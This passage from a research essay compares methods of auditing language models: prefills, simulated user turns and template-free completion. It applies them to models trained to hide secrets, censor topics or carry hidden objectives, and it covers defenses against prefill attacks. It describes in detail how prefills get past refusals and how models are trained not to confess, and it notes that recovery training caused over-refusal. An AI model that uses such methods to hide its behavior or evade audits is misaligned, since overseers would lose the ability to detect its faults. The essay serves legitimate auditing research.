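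Giving both speakers the same opening words may not separate the effect of the role from the effect of the words. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model could identify who is speaking, by the markers around a message or by the message's style and meaning. A sentence like "The gender I've concluded for you is:" sounds like an assistant wherever it appears. If a model relies partly on style and meaning, putting that sentence under the user's marker partly shifts the role back to the assistant. "For your information, I am:" instead reinforces the user role. An opening can therefore change the role as well as the direction of the text, and no wording is neutral for both speakers.

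### Where the user's turn did worse

The result is very different for censored history. Casademunt and colleagues had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 subjects that Chinese developers train their models to avoid. Qwen3-32B answered each one five times, and the researchers kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, 10 for tuning their methods and 90 for testing.

The researchers rated a refusal at 50 out of 100 for accuracy and a falsehood near zero, so this selection favored questions the model lies about over questions it refuses. Qwen3-32B refused only 6.4% of the time on the final set. The test is therefore hard for prefills, which are good at skipping refusals. They acknowledge that a set of always-refused questions would have been much more favorable to methods that remove refusal.

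GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model, provided the reference answers by answering every question 20 times. The reference set includes only facts that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and that another model judged correct, which left more than 1,500. Each tested method produced ten answers per question. Gemini 3 Flash gave each answer an honesty score from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness, and checked whether the answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact.

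The assistant prefill turned the question into the beginning of a statement without adding information. The user prefill had two main forms. In one, the model answered the question and the user's next message pushed back, for example with "No," followed by the same half-finished statement. In the other, a fixed refusal replaced the model's answer, and the user's message began with "Yes". The researchers compared the variants on the ten tuning questions and ran only the best one for each model on the test set. Both were forms of pushback. For Qwen3-32B, the best was the version fitted to the question, and for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, it was a general one that included "Are you sure?" and an appeal to the user's own sources.

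| Model and method | Honesty score | Facts stated per answer | Answers that contradict a fact | Refusals | Facts found over ten answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B, ordinary question | 42.8 | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, assistant prefill | 53.4 | 52.3% | 29.0% | 2.2% | 77.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, user prefill | 37.9 | 46.6% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, template-free | 62.9 | 53.5% | 16.9% | 5.2% | 85.1% |
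| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary question | 17.2 | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, assistant prefill | 23.1 | 21.5% | 48.3% | 9.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, user prefill | 15.5 | 8.6% | 14.9% | 0.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, template-free | 34.8 | 29.2% | 29.4% | 5.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, ordinary question | 94.0 | 82.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 97.8% |

On both models, prefilling the user's turn did worse than prefilling the assistant's turn, using plain text or asking an ordinary question. On the smaller model, the difference in honesty between the user prefill and the ordinary question is within the margin of error, but the user prefill produced far fewer facts. After ten attempts, 61% of the facts had not come up.

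The Qwen3-32B result is more interesting because the assistant and user prefills were almost identical apart from the "No,". The user turn scored 15.5 points lower. The two should have scored about the same if only the opening words mattered, and the user turn should have scored higher if the censorship were specific to the assistant role.

I would not read much into the 15.5 points, though, because the score may hardly measure what the user wrote.

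Since the model usually went on to write a censored assistant reply, much of the text Gemini graded was probably the assistant's. A cleaner test would grade only the words up to the end of the user's sentence. The pushback also followed the model's own censored answer, which could have influenced what the model wrote next, but Casademunt and colleagues found the same failure in variants without that answer.

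Drawing more samples didn't help much either. A single Qwen3-32B answer after a user prefill stated slightly more facts than an ordinary answer, but ten such answers together left out a quarter of the facts, compared with 9% for ten ordinary answers. The answers after the user prefill evidently varied less, so each additional sample added fewer new facts.

The smaller model's results need separate caution because its developers trained it to always reason before answering, and it writes out its reasoning even when the researchers close the reasoning block for it. This weakens any prefill, whether in the user turn or the assistant turn.

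### A described speaker and a longer conversation

Template-free completion gave the best results of the three. Its text stopped at the label "Unbiased AI:", so it changed the speaker without supplying any words of the answer. This is the study's best evidence for the persona view, although the passage before the label also describes the coming answer as more objective, which works much like an instruction. The persona view may also explain why the user's turn did so badly, since the plain text describes a candid character, while a user marker doesn't indicate whether the user is candid or well informed.

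Casademunt and colleagues repeated the template-free test on three much larger open models. The share of facts found over ten answers rose from 26.1% to 86.7% for DeepSeek-R1-0528, from 41.3% to 91.7% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 39.5% to 80.5% for Qwen3.5-397B. They tried neither kind of prefill on these models, so the evidence that the user's turn performs poorly comes from two Qwen3 models.

Another method worked about as well without changing the speaker or the opening words. The researchers put 16 unrelated questions, with truthful answers by the same model, before the censored question. Qwen3-32B's honesty score rose to 66.1, the highest of any method they tried on it, and the larger models also improved greatly. Replacing the truthful answers with random chat still raised honesty notably. The researchers suggest that censorship training may not carry over well from single questions to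 long conversations.

In every comparison between the two roles, some of the apparent effect of the speaker could come from an extra exchange. Sampling a user's follow-up adds at least one exchange to the conversation, while the usual assistant baseline is a single question. Extra exchanges don't always help, since the many example chats barely helped against the three secrets in Cywiński and colleagues' work, but a fair test would give both speakers conversations of the same length.

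### Openings that suggest an answer

An auditor who supplies the words "your gender is" will get a gender, and half of all random guesses will be right. If the model reveals the truth in a share r of trials and the auditor guesses in the rest, the accuracy is

a = r + (1 − r)/2, so r = 2a − 1

By this formula, the user prefill revealed the gender in about 95% of trials and the assistant prefill in 91%. The average assistant opening, which had 59% accuracy, revealed it in only 18%.

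A model could also always give the same answer, such as "a woman" after "I am:". Cywiński and colleagues controlled for this by averaging the scores of two versions of the model, one that treats the user as female and one that treats the user as male. A fixed answer would be right for only one of them, so it would score 50%.

When a secret is open-ended, the supplied opening words can lead to a false finding. The Taboo model, when made to name a word, produced "secret", and an auditor who didn't know the real word might have recorded that as a finding. One opening that Casademunt and colleagues tried suggests that official accounts hide information and that the true account is different. A model could continue it with a story about a cover-up whether or not there had been one. The assistant opening they finally used only restated the question, so it was much less leading.

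The most direct control is to give the same opening to the original model, before it was trained to keep the secret. If that model produces the same answer, the answer came from the opening or from general knowledge. Cywiński and colleagues ran this control for their white-box methods, in which the auditor also sees words read from the model's activations. When the model gave hints, words from the secretive model raised the auditor's success rate at guessing the hidden word from 42% to 84%. Words read the same way from the original Gemma model lowered it to 19%, so irrelevant evidence misled the auditor. They published no such control for the prefills. It would matter most for the encoded instruction, because the original Llama model might decode it just as readily.

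Outsiders usually have no uncensored version of a censored model to compare with, so researchers have to check its answers against known facts. Counting contradicted facts as well as stated ones shows why fewer refusals don't always mean more honesty. When Casademunt and colleagues used a version of the smaller Qwen3 model with its refusal direction removed, refusals fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, but answers that contradicted a fact rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. The user prefill had a low rate of contradictions, 14.9%, but it also stated hardly any facts.

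Repeated sampling can also expose made-up details, because they tend to change from one sample to the next. Casademunt and colleagues counted a fact as found only if more of the ten answers stated it than contradicted it. Cywiński and colleagues always took the most probable completion of a prefill, so their benchmark doesn't show how stable those completions are. But consistent answers can still be false, because a model can be trained to tell the same lie every time. When asked directly, the smaller Qwen3 model contradicted 43.8% of the facts more often than it stated them, so an auditor who trusted the majority answer would have accepted those falsehoods.

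### The missing comparison on harmful requests

Neither study used harmful requests, and no published study seems to have measured how often a model withholds harmful content in the user's turn with and without supplied opening words. The informal report that Qwen3-32B produces unsafe text more readily when writing as the user included no counts.

The closest measurement comes from Zhao and colleagues, who removed the template tokens that follow a harmful request. Their experiment can also be read as a test of the user's turn, because without the marker that closes that turn, everything the model writes is still part of the user's message under the template. The models still refused most of the requests, though fewer than with the full template. So refusal doesn't need the assistant's marker, but the marker makes it more likely.

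This is hard to reconcile with a strict persona view, unless the models inferred from the content alone that a reply was due and took on the assistant role themselves. The drop is also hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases, so a model that only added another sentence to the user's request would count as not refusing, even though it had revealed nothing.

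A proper experiment could use a harmless subject. Researchers could train a model to refuse all questions about baking bread, in the same way that developers train models to refuse dangerous ones, and keep a copy from before that training. They would then sample both copies in each of the four combinations of speaker and opening. For a combination c, the effect of the refusal training is

D(c) = P_before(c) − P_after(c)

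where P is the share of samples that contain usable baking instructions. Subtracting in this way solves a problem that an ordinary comparison would have. Users seldom recite recipes, so a low rate in the user's turn need not mean that the model is withholding anything. If the copy from before the training has the same low rate, D is zero. The conversation should still give the user some reason to describe a recipe, since a rate that starts near zero can't fall.

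The three views predict different patterns in D:

- If refusal belongs to the assistant, D should be large in the assistant's turn, even with an opening, and close to zero in the user's turn.
- If the first words of a reply decide the matter, D should be large for an ordinary question and small for both speakers once the researchers supply an opening.
- If post-training changes every voice, D should be clearly above zero in the user's turn, and an opening should not remove all of it.

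Each existing study leaves at least one of the following details open. Both speakers need the same opening words and equally long conversations. Researchers should choose the openings in advance and report the average over all of them, since reporting only the best one favors whichever speaker has more candidates. They should grade only the turn they are sampling and stop sampling when it ends. Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 390 independent samples for each rate.

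The experiment should also include a base model. *Base LLMs refuse too* reports that models with no chat training refuse some harmful requests when the text has plain "USER" and "ASSISTANT" labels, so not every refusal comes from post-training. Kwon found that base models continue a harmful opening much as chat models do, so a prefill can succeed without defeating a safeguard.

Researchers could test real harmful requests without generating the harmful content. They could compute the probability that the user turn and the assistant turn each begin with a standard refusal, then repeat the calculation after a fixed harmless opening. This would show whether the tendency to refuse depends on whose turn it is, but not whether the model would go on to reveal anything.

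## What user-turn samples tell an auditor who does not know what to look for

The comparisons of role and opening words all used secrets that the researchers already knew, and Cywiński and colleagues told their auditing model what kind of secret to expect. Someone auditing a new model does not know whether it flatters its users, lies about one subject, favors one country or has nothing to hide. A user turn that begins "Yes, it's:" is useful to an auditor who already suspects a secret word, but an auditor with no suspicion first needs samples that suggest what the model might be hiding.

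### Four teams and one hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether people could find a model's hidden objective without being told anything about it. They gave four teams the Haiku model they had trained to exploit the supposed flaws of reward models. After an open-ended investigation, each team had to explain the model's strange habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and list other habits with the same cause. A correct report had to trace the habit to the model's beliefs about reward models and name more than 90% of the 52 flaws.

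| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights and training data | An internal feature led to the training documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Strange habits and prefills, then an internal feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights (which it used only for sampling) and training data | Prefills, then a search of the training data | 10 |
| 4 | Sampling through an interface, no training data | Never found it | More than 70 |

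The hours cover a team's work until the team discovered that the model had information about the flaws. After that, the full list was easy to get.

The first three teams received a pretraining corpus of 4.5 million sequences. About 450 of these, or one in every 10,000, were invented documents about the flaws, and finding one practically solved the game. Teams 1 and 2 found them with sparse autoencoders, tools that split a model's activations into separate features. Researchers interpret each feature by reading the training texts that activate it most. One member of Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviors and reached the right feature in 90 minutes. But when Marks, Treutlein and colleagues later used the same sentence as a query in an ordinary search by meaning, one of the invented documents came up 20th. That search didn't use the audited model, so a team could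 plausibly have solved the game from the training data alone.

Team 3 is more relevant to sampling methods. It started the assistant's reply as if it were a private note about what not to mention, and sampled hundreds of continuations. Reward models and an Oxford study kept coming up. For one such opening, 11% of replies mentioned reward models or the type of training that uses them, even though the secrecy training had covered openings like this. The team planned to search the corpus for those terms. Slightly before doing so, it found a document by searching for two invented people's names, an unrealistic shortcut that worked because the models that wrote the training data kept reusing the same names. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues judge from the team's discussions that the planned search would have come next and succeeded immediately.

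All of these clues came from the assistant's turn. The researchers tried user-turn sampling only after the game, when they knew the answer, and only 1.2% of the transcripts contained a revealing user turn. Team 3 did let the model write from an empty prompt, and a few of the long texts briefly mentioned the reward-model flaws, but the team didn't notice. The earlier estimate that 244 user-turn transcripts would probably include a revelation therefore doesn't show how many a blind auditor would have to read.

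Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the model's reward-seeking habits and never found their cause. It came close at times, for example when the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. The team could in principle have succeeded, because the model describes the Oxford study in detail to anyone who asks about it by name. But Team 4 couldn't rule out the simpler explanation that the developer had trained each habit directly. The other teams could check this in the training data, which looked like normal chat and contained no demonstrations of some of the habits.

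Three of the four teams used prefills, but only two of them learned anything about reward models that way. The one that didn't was probably Team 4, since Team 1 finished so quickly by another route. If so, Team 4 used the same kind of method as Team 3 but had no corpus where it could follow up a clue. The teams also differed in size and background, so the game can't show how much of the difference in results came from access.

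### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues use an AI agent as the auditor instead, which lets them repeat the same audit many times with different tools.

The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to act as PRISM-4, a model from an invented company. Each version has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering every user, making up citations on AI safety, or subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They implanted each behavior in two ways. For the document-trained models, they generated 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 showed the behavior. For the demonstration-trained models, they used 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behavior and 3,000 ordinary conversations, and computed the loss only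 on the assistant's messages.

Many of these models admitted to the behavior when asked, so the researchers also trained them against confession. An automated interrogator drew out confessions with prompts and prefills, and another model rewrote the replies to remove the admissions. The researchers trained half of the models to imitate the rewritten replies with supervised fine-tuning, and the other half with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviors with two ways of implanting them and two ways of training against confession gives 56 models.

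The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. In every condition it could write system prompts, send messages and continue conversations, and in most it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses at the hidden behavior, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Each condition had 896 runs, 16 on each model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
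| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Assistant prefill, user-turn sampling or template-free completion, used one sample at a time | 34.5–35.0%, depending on the tool |
| Assistant prefill, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| User-turn sampling, with a helper model writing many varied contexts | 53.2% |
| Template-free completion, with a helper model writing many varied texts | 58.0% |

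Giving the agent plain user-turn sampling did not help it. With a helper model, all three methods worked much better, and about equally well. The 1.6-point difference between user-turn sampling and assistant prefill is, by my calculation, less than one standard error (about 2.4 points for a difference between two sets of 896 runs). The benchmark therefore provides no evidence that sampling the user's turn reveals more than prefilling the assistant's turn.

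It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from changing the speaker, the opening or the format. The helper's tool could return 100 samples of up to 128 tokens in a single call, and these didn't count toward the agent's limit of 25,000 tokens. The agent could therefore get up to 12,800 tokens of evidence by writing one short instruction. None of the 12 tools offers the same bulk sampling for ordinary questions. Having the assistant answer a batch of 100 varied questions in the usual way might produce much of the same improvement.

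Template-free completion leads because of its results on the document-trained models. With a helper, it succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the models given supervised training against confession and 82.6% on those trained with KTO. Its overall rate was 58.0%, so its average on the demonstration-trained models must have been only about 31%. As in the reward-model experiment, the document-trained models were probably reproducing the documents that described their secret.

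The agent did worst on models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO, succeeding in 22.2% of runs averaged over all tools. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. With 224 runs per tool on these models, a gain of that size could easily be due to chance. If a real developer's model is more like these than like the document-trained ones, user-turn sampling might add nothing to an ordinary conversation.

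All 56 models had something to find, so the benchmark does not show how often an agent would wrongly flag a benign model. An agent gets ten guesses per run, so it can make up to nine wrong ones and still succeed. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two benign models in a test of Anthropic's own audits. A person working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither benign model, but nobody had trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

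### Evidence that the agent fails to use

*AuditBench* also reports what its researchers call a tool-to-agent gap. They had tested each tool by running it on fixed prompts and having a classifier judge whether the outputs pointed to the hidden behavior. Some tools passed this test but did not help the agent find the behavior. The chance that a tool leads to a discovery is roughly a product:

P(discovery) = P(agent uses the tool) × P(evidence appears, if used) × P(agent draws the right conclusion, if evidence appears)

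The fixed test mainly measures the middle term. Suppose a tool produces good evidence 90% of the time, but the agent uses it in a third of runs and interprets the evidence correctly half the time. The tool then leads to a discovery in only 15% of runs.

The figure of a third in that example is real. An agent given template-free completion without a helper used it at least once in only a third of runs. With this plain version, the agent succeeded in only about 15% of runs on the behaviors of document-trained models that the helper's version reliably exposed. The agent also used prefills poorly, often supplying words that the model would probably have written anyway.

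More evidence can also distract an agent. In one condition, the agent could read summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated auditing system, had already held with the model. The agent then asked the model its own questions about a third as often, and in half of those runs it used them to follow up Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation. Overall success fell to 30.9%. The summaries helped with some behaviors. In 41 of 64 runs with the summaries, the agent recognized a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, compared with 17 without them. But for a model that withholds information from people who might harm animals, the agent's successes fell from 60 to 37.

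Steering a model's activations towards honesty did even worse, with a success rate of 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed up on these false confessions. An auditor who samples the user's turn faces a similar risk, since a simulated user can accuse the assistant of anything. Most of these accusations will come from stories about deceptive AI in the training data, and few, if any, from something the model has learned about itself. I don't know of any measurement of how often this happens.

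An auditor can have good evidence and still not think of the right hypothesis. One model's conversations become much peppier as they go on. Petri's summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent read it as sycophancy. Checking whether a text fits a known behavior is much easier than thinking of the behavior in the first place. Team 3 had the same difficulty with its samples from an empty prompt.

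### Users who say they work at Anthropic

The best case for using user-turn sampling to find unknown traits is a behavior called Contextual Optimism. PRISM-4 gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and responds normally to everyone else. An agent that never says it works at Anthropic will see nothing unusual, however long it questions the model.

The agent rarely found the behavior through ordinary chat, and none of the white-box tools helped. When it had user-turn sampling and a helper, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one. The researchers had used supervised training to teach both models not to confess. The helper wrote contexts, each with a system message and sometimes a short exchange, and the model wrote the user's next message. In some of these messages, the user claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent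 then posed as users from various AI laboratories, compared the replies and discovered the favoritism.

The simulated users revealed the condition that triggers the behavior, and they didn't need to know about the behavior to do so. This avoids a weakness of the persona view, which is that a realistic user would not know the assistant's secret. A realistic user is useful to the auditor here because the secret depends on who the user is. The training against confession also left this clue in place, because it removed admissions from the assistant's replies, and a user's mention of an employer is not an admission.

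The researchers chose this case as a showcase, but 14 or 15 successes out of 16 are unlikely to be a fluke. They also developed their tools on six other behaviors, not on Contextual Optimism.

The method should work best for traits triggered by something in the user's message, which ordinary questioning is most likely to miss. Another PRISM-4 model hides messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the context suggests that it is producing synthetic training data. Its simulated users might ask for such data unusually often. A model that flatters everyone has no trigger, so its simulated users would probably look normal, though ordinary chat exposes flattery anyway. I inferred these predictions from the one case.

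### Where an invented user comes from

If simulated users reveal what kind of user the model was trained on, they should resemble its training data in general. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) provided early evidence of this, though its purpose was to produce training data cheaply, not to audit models. The researchers gave Llama 3 chat models only the text that precedes a user's first message, including the marker that opens the turn. Each model wrote a request and closed the turn. The researchers then gave the request back to the same model and recorded its answer.

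Repeating this produced 4 million requests with answers. In one of the two collections, more than half of the requests asked for information, and many others concerned creative writing, advice, planning or mathematics. On some tests, a Llama 3 base model trained on this material did about as well as Meta's official chat model of the same size, so the simulated users were evidently realistic enough to train on.

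Shekkizhar and colleagues may have collected worse user turns because they sampled a different point in the conversation. An opening message doesn't have to respond to anything, so a model that writes a new question after every user marker will do well at it. In later turns, Xu and colleagues found that their models, especially the smaller one, occasionally stopped writing as the user, so they added instructions to keep them in that role. An auditor who wants to learn what users a model predicts should therefore sample both opening messages and follow-ups.

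A good simulated request could still come from general knowledge of what people ask chatbots. To show that it comes from training data, researchers need a model whose training data is public. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) used OLMo 2, which had supervised fine-tuning on about 939,000 public examples, and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which had reinforcement learning on public mathematics questions.

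They sampled OLMo 2's 13-billion-parameter version a million times, starting from the marker that opens the user's turn. A separate model turned each sample x and each training example dᵢ into a list of numbers of length one, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The score of a sample is its similarity to the closest training example:

s(x) = maxᵢ e(x) · e(dᵢ)

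A score of 1 means the embeddings are identical. After reading pairs of texts at various scores, Barbero and colleagues chose 0.95 as the threshold for calling a sample memorized.

Barbero and colleagues used embeddings because comparing texts letter by letter missed obvious copies. In one sample, OLMo 2 reproduced a training question about the value of an arithmetic expression, but with different wrong multiple-choice answers. The embedding score was 0.986, while the letter-by-letter similarity was only 0.699, below the usual threshold of 0.9. The researchers estimate that letter-by-letter comparison misses at least nine out of ten memorized samples.

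They plot the scores as a distribution and give no overall match rate for either model. In the comparison most relevant to user-turn sampling, 1,000 samples that started from the user's marker had an average score of 0.892, and 1,000 that started only from the token that separates documents averaged 0.857. The user's marker brings the samples closer to the post-training data, but only modestly, and the average score is well below the threshold. A new school mathematics problem might also closely match one of the 939,000 examples by chance. Scoring questions that the model never trained on would show how much of the resemblance is due to memorization.

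Among 100,000 samples from Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, some contained a training question word for word, followed by the model's own reasoning and the correct answer. Barbero and colleagues also computed how probable the training questions were before and after reinforcement learning. Many became more probable, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Even at 10⁻⁵, an auditor would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a particular question. Sampling is much better at revealing a common theme in the training data than at recovering a particular example.

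Common themes can also hide rare ones. Barbero and colleagues found that OLMo 2 had memorized some examples far better than others, particularly those that appeared in many versions or resembled text from earlier training. In *Magpie*, a safety classifier flagged less than 1% of the data as possibly harmful, although Meta presumably trained the models to refuse many kinds of harmful request. So an auditor should not expect refusal training to leave an equally clear trace in the user's turn. Demonstrations of Contextual Optimism made up half of that model's training conversations, a far larger share than any one trait would have in a commercial model's training.

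### How masked training could reach the user's turn

The demonstration-trained PRISM-4 wrote users who work at Anthropic. This is puzzling because its demonstration training counted errors only on the assistant's messages, so it did not reward the model for predicting such users. The document-trained model's behavior is less puzzling, since its documents described how PRISM-4 treats Anthropic's researchers.

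The same puzzle arises with models other than PRISM-4. Xu and colleagues remark that their method works even on models whose developers masked the users' requests, and suggest that the models retain some implicit memory of those requests. Barbero and colleagues report that models reproduced some training questions word for word despite masking. Reinforcement learning also normally leaves the question out of the objective, which covers only the tokens the model writes in response.

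Barbero and colleagues speculate that the explanation is the spillover described earlier, in which a training step on the assistant's text also changes the probability of user text.

This could easily happen when a reply repeats the user's words. In Barbero and colleagues' example from Open-Reasoner-Zero, the response begins by restating the problem. PRISM-4's overly kind feedback may similarly have mentioned that the user works at Anthropic. Training on the assistant's turn would then have included the word "Anthropic", and the model might have become more likely to write it in the user's turn too. This is my inference, and nobody has tested it on these models.

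Two less interesting explanations are possible. The statement about masking covers only the stage that implanted the behavior. The later training against confession reused 1,000 of the demonstrations, and if it trained the model on the user's words, there is no puzzle. The contexts could also have contributed, because the helper that wrote them was an Anthropic model and may have mentioned Anthropic.

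A known data error cannot explain the two successes with Contextual Optimism, because it affected only the KTO models and both successes came from models with supervised training. In the first version of the KTO data, an average of 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's reply should have been. The resulting models often finished their reply and then wrote the user's next message. A classifier flagged an invented user turn in 66.3% of the worst-affected model's test responses. After the researchers corrected the data and retrained the model, the classifier flagged 0.6%, all of them false alarms. The researchers then repeated all their experiments. The error shows how easily a mistake in the data can train a model to write as the user without the developer intending it.

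Researchers could settle most of this by training two copies of PRISM-4 on the same demonstrations, masking the user's words at every stage for one copy and never for the other. They could then give both copies the same contexts and count how many sampled user turns mention Anthropic.

### Reading a recurring theme

An auditor who notices that many simulated users mention Anthropic must decide whether that is unusual. The best reference is a related model without the suspected training, sampled in the same contexts. If the theme appears in a share p of the audited model's samples and a share q of the reference model's, each sample with the theme multiplies the odds that it came from the audited model by p/q. With hypothetical rates of 20% and 1%, a single such user is strong evidence of a difference between the models. At 20% and 15%, the theme is barely worth following up. An outside auditor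 of a commercial model usually has no such reference and can only compare the model with those from other developers, which differ in many other ways.

A real difference also has more than one possible cause. If the sampled users keep asking about the Tiananmen protests, the developer may have trained the model to avoid the subject, or may have collected questions about it to make the answers more accurate. Both kinds of training use the same kind of question, so the auditor has to put the question to the assistant to find out which kind of answer the model learned. With Contextual Optimism, the agent found the favoritism only when it compared how PRISM-4 treated users from different laboratories.

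## Whether training and access rules can close these routes

The audit that exposed PRISM-4's favoritism relied on a model that writes realistic user messages and on software that lets an auditor sample them. A developer can change both. More training might make the model withhold as much in the user turn as it does in the assistant turn, but that depends on why the two turns differ.

### What each view predicts

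If refusal is a trait of the assistant character, training on the assistant's replies can prevent disclosures only in the assistant's turn. A developer who also wanted the simulated user to withhold the same information would have to train that character too, then the narrator of a report about the assistant, then any other character an auditor thought of. Such disclosures would remain possible as long as assistants are built from models that can write as any character.

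If the first words of a reply determine whether a model refuses, the weakness comes from the choice of training examples. Developers have mostly used refusals that start at the first word, and they could add some that start later. On this view, it hardly matters whose turn the model is writing, so a model that learns to abandon a bad opening in the assistant's turn should also abandon one in the user's.

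If post-training changes every voice the model writes in, heavier training could stop the user turn from revealing what the assistant turn withholds, even if no developer plans it. This would happen first for the subjects developers train on most.

Researchers could compare these predictions by training only the assistant's turn against supplied openings and then measuring both turns. As before, P(u, w) and P(a, w) are the chances that the user's turn and the assistant's turn reveal the secret after supplied words. The share of the improvement that carries over to the user is

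T = [P_before(u, w) − P_after(u, w)] / [P_before(a, w) − P_after(a, w)]

The persona view predicts a T near 0, the first-words view predicts one near 1, and the third view predicts a value in between. For example, if the assistant's rate fell from 50% to 10% and the user's fell from 40% to 30%, T would be 0.25.

### A model already trained to resist prefills

The secrecy training of the Haiku model with the hidden objective covered prefills like Team 3's private note. The note still led the model to mention reward models or training on human feedback in 11% of replies. Marks and colleagues report that another 23% mentioned AI training in some other way, and 16% described specific habits the model had learned, such as putting chocolate in recipes. The last group may overlap with the other two, so between 34% and 50% of the replies revealed something about the model's training.

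Some of that is weak evidence, because any chat model might bring up its training when it has to finish a sentence about what it should not mention. The 16% are stronger evidence, since there is no reason to expect an ordinary model to name chocolate.

Marks and colleagues believe the prefill would have worked even better without the training, but they give no rate from before the training, so the size of its effect is unknown. The training was also short. *AuditBench* trained its models not to confess in response to prefills, and found that single assistant prefills worked no better than ordinary chat.

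Marks and colleagues expect that future models may resist prefills by correcting themselves better, and they speculate that sampling other characters could still work then. Their figures don't yet show such an advantage. For this model, the prefill revealed far more than the simulated user, even though the training covered only the prefill.

### Teaching a reply to recover

Qi and colleagues proposed the most direct remedy for refusals that depend on the first few words. The developer takes a harmful request, places the beginning of a harmful answer in the assistant's turn, and follows it with a refusal. Training then minimizes

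L = − log p_θ(refusal | request, opening)

For the Taboo model, such an example would follow "My secret is" with "not something I can tell you". Training on it would lower the probability of "gold" right after "My secret is", where ordinary refusal training might leave it unchanged.

*Any-Depth Alignment* tested how far this protection extends. The researchers had a deliberately misaligned model write long harmful answers, then gave the first 500 tokens of each to several versions of Gemma 2 9B. The ranges cover four sets of harmful requests.

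| Defense | Refused after 500 tokens of a harmful answer |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.0–1.3% |
| Recovery training | 47.0–61.3% |
| Asking the model whether its reply so far is harmful | 95.0–99.2% |
| Reopening the assistant's turn and letting the model continue | 79.2–93.6% |
| Reopening the assistant's turn and reading a probe there | 99.7–100% |

Recovery training helps a great deal, but less as the supplied text gets longer. Later fine-tuning can also undo it. When the researchers fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on ordinary instructions for as few as 50 steps, its refusal rate after a 100-token opening dropped from 90% to 10%. Someone who adapts an open model for customer service could therefore remove the protection without knowing it was there.

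Thorough commercial training had a similar limit in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers describe as strongly trained in this respect, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

The training can also make a model refuse too much. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) tested recovery-trained versions of five models on 50 harmless requests that sound harmful. Llama 3 8B answered 98% of them before the training and 26% afterwards, and its score for general conversation fell from 6.4 to 3.8 out of 10. Gemma 2 9B still answered all 50, and Qwen2.5-14B answered slightly more than before. These side effects evidently depend on the model and on how it is trained.

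### Reopening the assistant's turn

The methods in the last two rows of the table don't change the model's weights. In both, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation at regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, and adds the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn. In one method, the model then writes up to 20 tokens in the copy, and the software stops the real reply if they contain a refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and lets the reply continue. In the other, the software uses a probe of the model's activations at the inserted tokens to decide whether to stop the reply, so the model doesn't need to generate any extra text.

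The harmful text is still in the context when the model refuses, so a bad opening doesn't prevent it from refusing later. Both the persona view and the first-words view can explain this, because the inserted marker brings back the assistant persona and gives the reply a new first word.

The probe version was more reliable. It refused nearly every time at depths of up to 2,500 tokens and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests put to Gemma. After 1,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, it still caught more than 99% of 100-token openings. But *Any-Depth Alignment* acknowledges that anyone who controls the model can leave out the check, so it suits hosted services much better than downloadable models.

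### Building refusal from several parts

Coalson and Hong try to make refusal harder to disable by having the model learn it repeatedly. In each round, they search for a direction in the model's activations whose removal stops it from refusing. They then remove this direction and all those from earlier rounds, at every layer and token:

h′ = h − QQᵀh

Here h is an activation, and the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far. The researchers train the model to refuse harmful requests again with those directions missing, so it has to refuse by some other means. A second part of the loss keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's. They run ten rounds and keep the version that does best on a separate set of prompts.

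The researchers tested prefills by supplying the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable answer. The share of harmful replies, averaged over five models, fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. But Llama 3 8B still wrote something harmful 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, so the other four models must have averaged about 6%.

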